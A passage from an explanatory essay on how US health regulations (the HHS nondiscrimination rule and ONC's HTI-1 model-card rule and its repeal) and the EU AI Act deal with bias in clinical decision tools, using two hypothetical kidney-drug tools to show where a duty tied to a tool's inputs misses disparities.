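Parts (b) and (c) were still in the regulations on 8 February 2026, when CustomsMobile (2024), a website that republishes them, last checked for updates. In October 2026 another office of the same department cited the nondiscrimination rule as a reason for dropping one of its own requirements, which implies that the rule was still in force. A federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule in October 2025, but its ruling concerned the extension of sex discrimination to gender identity and left the duty to look for inputs in place.

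Enforcement of the provision on decision tools is harder to judge. Publicly reported penalties are hard to find, if there are any. The civil rights office sent its letter ten days before Donald Trump took office, and his administration may read "reasonable efforts" more loosely.

### Two hypothetical hospital tools

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two tools that recommend a drug to protect damaged kidneys. Both rely on creatinine, which is lower in women than in men with equally poor kidney function.

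- Tool A recommends the drug for men with a creatinine of at least 1.5 mg/dL and women with at least 1.2.
- Tool B recommends it for anyone with a creatinine of at least 1.5 who weighs at least 50 kg.

Suppose 200 men and 200 women have equally damaged kidneys, but the women's creatinine is 20% lower throughout. Tool A's cutoff is also 20% lower for women (1.2 rather than 1.5), so it selects the same share of each sex, say 60%, or 120 men and 120 women. Under Tool B, the same 120 men reach 1.5, but perhaps only 60 women do. If the weight limit then excludes 2 of those men and 10 of those women, 118 men and 50 women get the drug.

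| Duty | Tool A (names sex) | Tool B (weight and creatinine) |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the tool, part (b) | applies | does not apply |
| Reduce the risk, part (c) | applies | does not apply, on the wording of the rule |
| Do not discriminate, part (a) | applies | applies, but someone has to show discrimination |

The duty to identify inputs covers the tool that treats the sexes alike but not the one that gives women the drug less than half as often. A lawyer might argue that creatinine "measures" a disability, since kidney failure can count as one under American law. That would bring Tool B under part (b), but the hospital would then be checking for discrimination against people with kidney disease and could still overlook the tool's effect on women.

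Some evidence supports a wider reading of part (c). The civil rights office gives the pulse oximeter as an example of a tool that may need mitigation. The fingertip device estimates blood oxygen from light passing through the skin, and it can read too high in patients with darker skin even though nobody enters the patient's race. HHS also summarises the duty, without mentioning inputs, as reducing discrimination once a hospital becomes aware of the potential for it. On that reading, a hospital that learned about Tool B's effect on women would have to act. But the text of part (c) covers only tools "identified in paragraph (b)", and a hospital's lawyers would probably rely on that wording.

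That leaves the general ban in part (a), which doesn't depend on inputs. It doesn't require the hospital to look for a disparity, so a patient or an official would have to find one and then show that it amounts to discrimination. Tool B's developer may not have intended to disadvantage women, and American law is much less settled on unequal effects than on intentional unequal treatment. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unequal effects. Part (a) formally covers Tool B, but the current government seems unlikely to investigate.

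The hospital could find the problem quite easily by taking patients whose kidney disease another test has confirmed and counting how many men and women each tool selects. A gap as large as Tool B's would probably show up with about 40 patients of each sex, but part (b) does not require this count.

### The disclosure rule that ends on 28 December

Until recently, a second American rule could have helped with Tool B. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), also part of HHS, certifies the software that hospitals use for patient records. Its HTI-1 rule required developers of certified software to publish facts about any predictive tool they supplied with it. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the definition of such a tool, which covers technology that learns relationships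 from training data and produces a prediction, classification or recommendation. The five-line HIV rule would qualify if a developer built it into certified software, but the FDA's restriction on Descovy would not, because officials wrote it themselves.

The requirement began on 1 January 2025, according to ONC's *HTI Timeline Fact Sheet* (2023). Developers had to provide 31 "source attributes", which people in the industry call a model card. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists several, including whether the tool used specific demographic data, what it was for, what it should not be used for, and what data the developer had trained and tested it on. The developer also had to describe how it had tried to make the output fair and report any fairness measurements it had.

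For Tool B, the entry on demographic data would have been as unhelpful as part (b), because the developer would have correctly reported that the tool did not use sex. The entries on training data and fairness could have been more useful. A hospital committee would have had a reason to ask for fairness results for women if it read that "18% of training patients were women" or saw that those results were missing. But HTI-1 only required disclosure, so a developer could comply by accurately describing a poor fairness check.

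ONC has now withdrawn the requirement. It had proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria and all of the model card rules, according to its summary in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The final rule, HTI-5, came out on 26 October 2026. It removes only 14 criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*), but it still removes the model card rules. Developers also no longer have to manage the risks of their predictive tools or keep the published information up to date (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

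GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office, gives the effective date as 28 December 2026, though a few parts take effect on 1 January 2027. As of early December, the old requirement is therefore still formally in force.

ONC gave several reasons. Its proposal cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the final rule, adds that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that ONC considers algorithm safety a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule.

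The apartment experiments support ONC's point about clinicians, since people who saw the model's formula while they worked were often worse at catching its mistakes. But most of the public comments opposed the removal, and some commenters pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who buy tools and check their safety. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels, which a school's catering manager can use even if no child reads them.

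ONC's reliance on the nondiscrimination rule is less convincing, because that rule depends partly on the information ONC is removing. A hospital has to know a tool's inputs to comply with part (b). When the civil rights office judges whether a hospital's efforts were reasonable, it may consider what information was available and whether the developer had supplied any. If developers disclose less, a hospital can more easily say that it made a reasonable effort and found nothing. A large hospital can still use its purchase contracts to require developers to disclose the 31 attributes, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, but a small clinic may not have the bargaining power.

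The FDA will often not fill the gap either. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision software from regulation as a medical device if it lets a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption has other conditions, but a short, readable rule is a good candidate for it, and both of the hospital's kidney tools could qualify. Readable tools can therefore get less official scrutiny, on the assumption that clinicians will catch their faults.

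### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, starts from what a system is used for. Software that recommends treatments usually counts as a medical device in Europe, and most such software needs approval from an independent body. An AI system that needs this approval is "high-risk" under the Act, whatever its inputs. If a company had learned Tool B from patient data and sold it as a device, the Act would cover it as it covers Tool A. The American rule also covers rules written by hand, such as a set of thresholds chosen by doctors, but the Act probably would not, because it does not treat rules defined solely by people as AI.

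Three of the Act's duties bear on bias:

- Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take steps against them. The data must be sufficiently representative of the patients the system is meant for. Under strict conditions, developers may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias.
- Article 13 requires instructions that let users interpret the output. Where appropriate, these must report how well the system performs for specific groups of people.
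- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, which includes overriding it and staying alert to the tendency to trust it too much.

Article 10 is the most promising provision for Tool B. A developer that examined its data properly would compare men and women with equally damaged kidneys and see that the tool missed more of the women. But the Act sets no limit on the size of such a gap, and the phrase "where appropriate" gives developers some room to omit group results from the instructions.

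Human oversight has a mixed record. In the X-ray experiment described earlier, clinicians made many wrong diagnoses by following a biased model. In an American pilot that uses AI to help decide in advance whether Medicare will pay for a treatment, people intervened much more. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and that the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. These figures don't show whether the AI or the reviewers treated any group worse, and a reviewer looking at one request at a time could hardly notice if they did.

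As of December 2026, none of these duties applies yet to AI in medical devices. Under the Act, they were originally due to start on 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 August 2028 at the latest. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed regulating AI in medical devices mainly through device law, so the Act's high-risk duties would no longer apply directly to such AI.

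### For and against checking inputs

The American approach is practical because reading a list of inputs takes little work, and two people who read the same list will usually agree on whether it includes sex. An inspector can check the answer years later. A hospital can read the list before treating anyone with the tool, while comparing outcomes means waiting until some patients may already have been harmed. Reading the list also works for a clinic with 30 patients, which could learn almost nothing from a subgroup audit. For race, there are few tools to investigate, since Obra and colleagues found that few clinical instruments include it, but the kidney equation shows that those few can include a seriously flawed one.

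So many medical scores use age as an input that a hospital taking the duty literally would have to examine a large share of its tools, most of which use age for good reasons. Part (b) would arguably also cover every AI system that reads a patient's entire record, because nearly every record mentions the patient's age and sex. The list of inputs would then no longer help a hospital decide which of these systems to examine first.

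Applying part (b) to tools discussed earlier shows how loosely it tracks actual disparities. (The table assumes that an American hospital uses each one.)

| Tool | Sensitive inputs | Does part (b) pick it up? | What is known about disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-line HIV rule | age, and perhaps disability through haemophilia | yes | nobody has published a count by sex |
| Old liver score | none | no | women got fewer transplants |
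| MELD 3.0 | sex | yes | the gap in transplant rates between the sexes closed |
| Care-management algorithm | age and sex | yes | Black patients ranked below equally sick white patients |

The last row is especially awkward for the rule, because a hospital would have identified the algorithm by its use of age and sex, looked into those, and had no particular reason to check race. DLA Piper similarly criticizes the rule for not directly addressing implicit bias, which the firm considers a major source of AI bias in health care.

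A duty tied to inputs also gives developers a reason to remove them. To spare its customers the paperwork, Tool A's maker could delete the separate limit for women and use 1.5 for everyone. Part (b) would no longer apply, and the number of women getting the drug would fall from 120 to 60. A hospital could make the same mistake by copying the remedy for the kidney equation, where removing race was right. Part (c) doesn't require anyone to delete an input, so a hospital could keep Tool A and record why women need a lower limit. That takes more thought than deleting the limit, because the hospital would need to know how creatinine differs between women and men.
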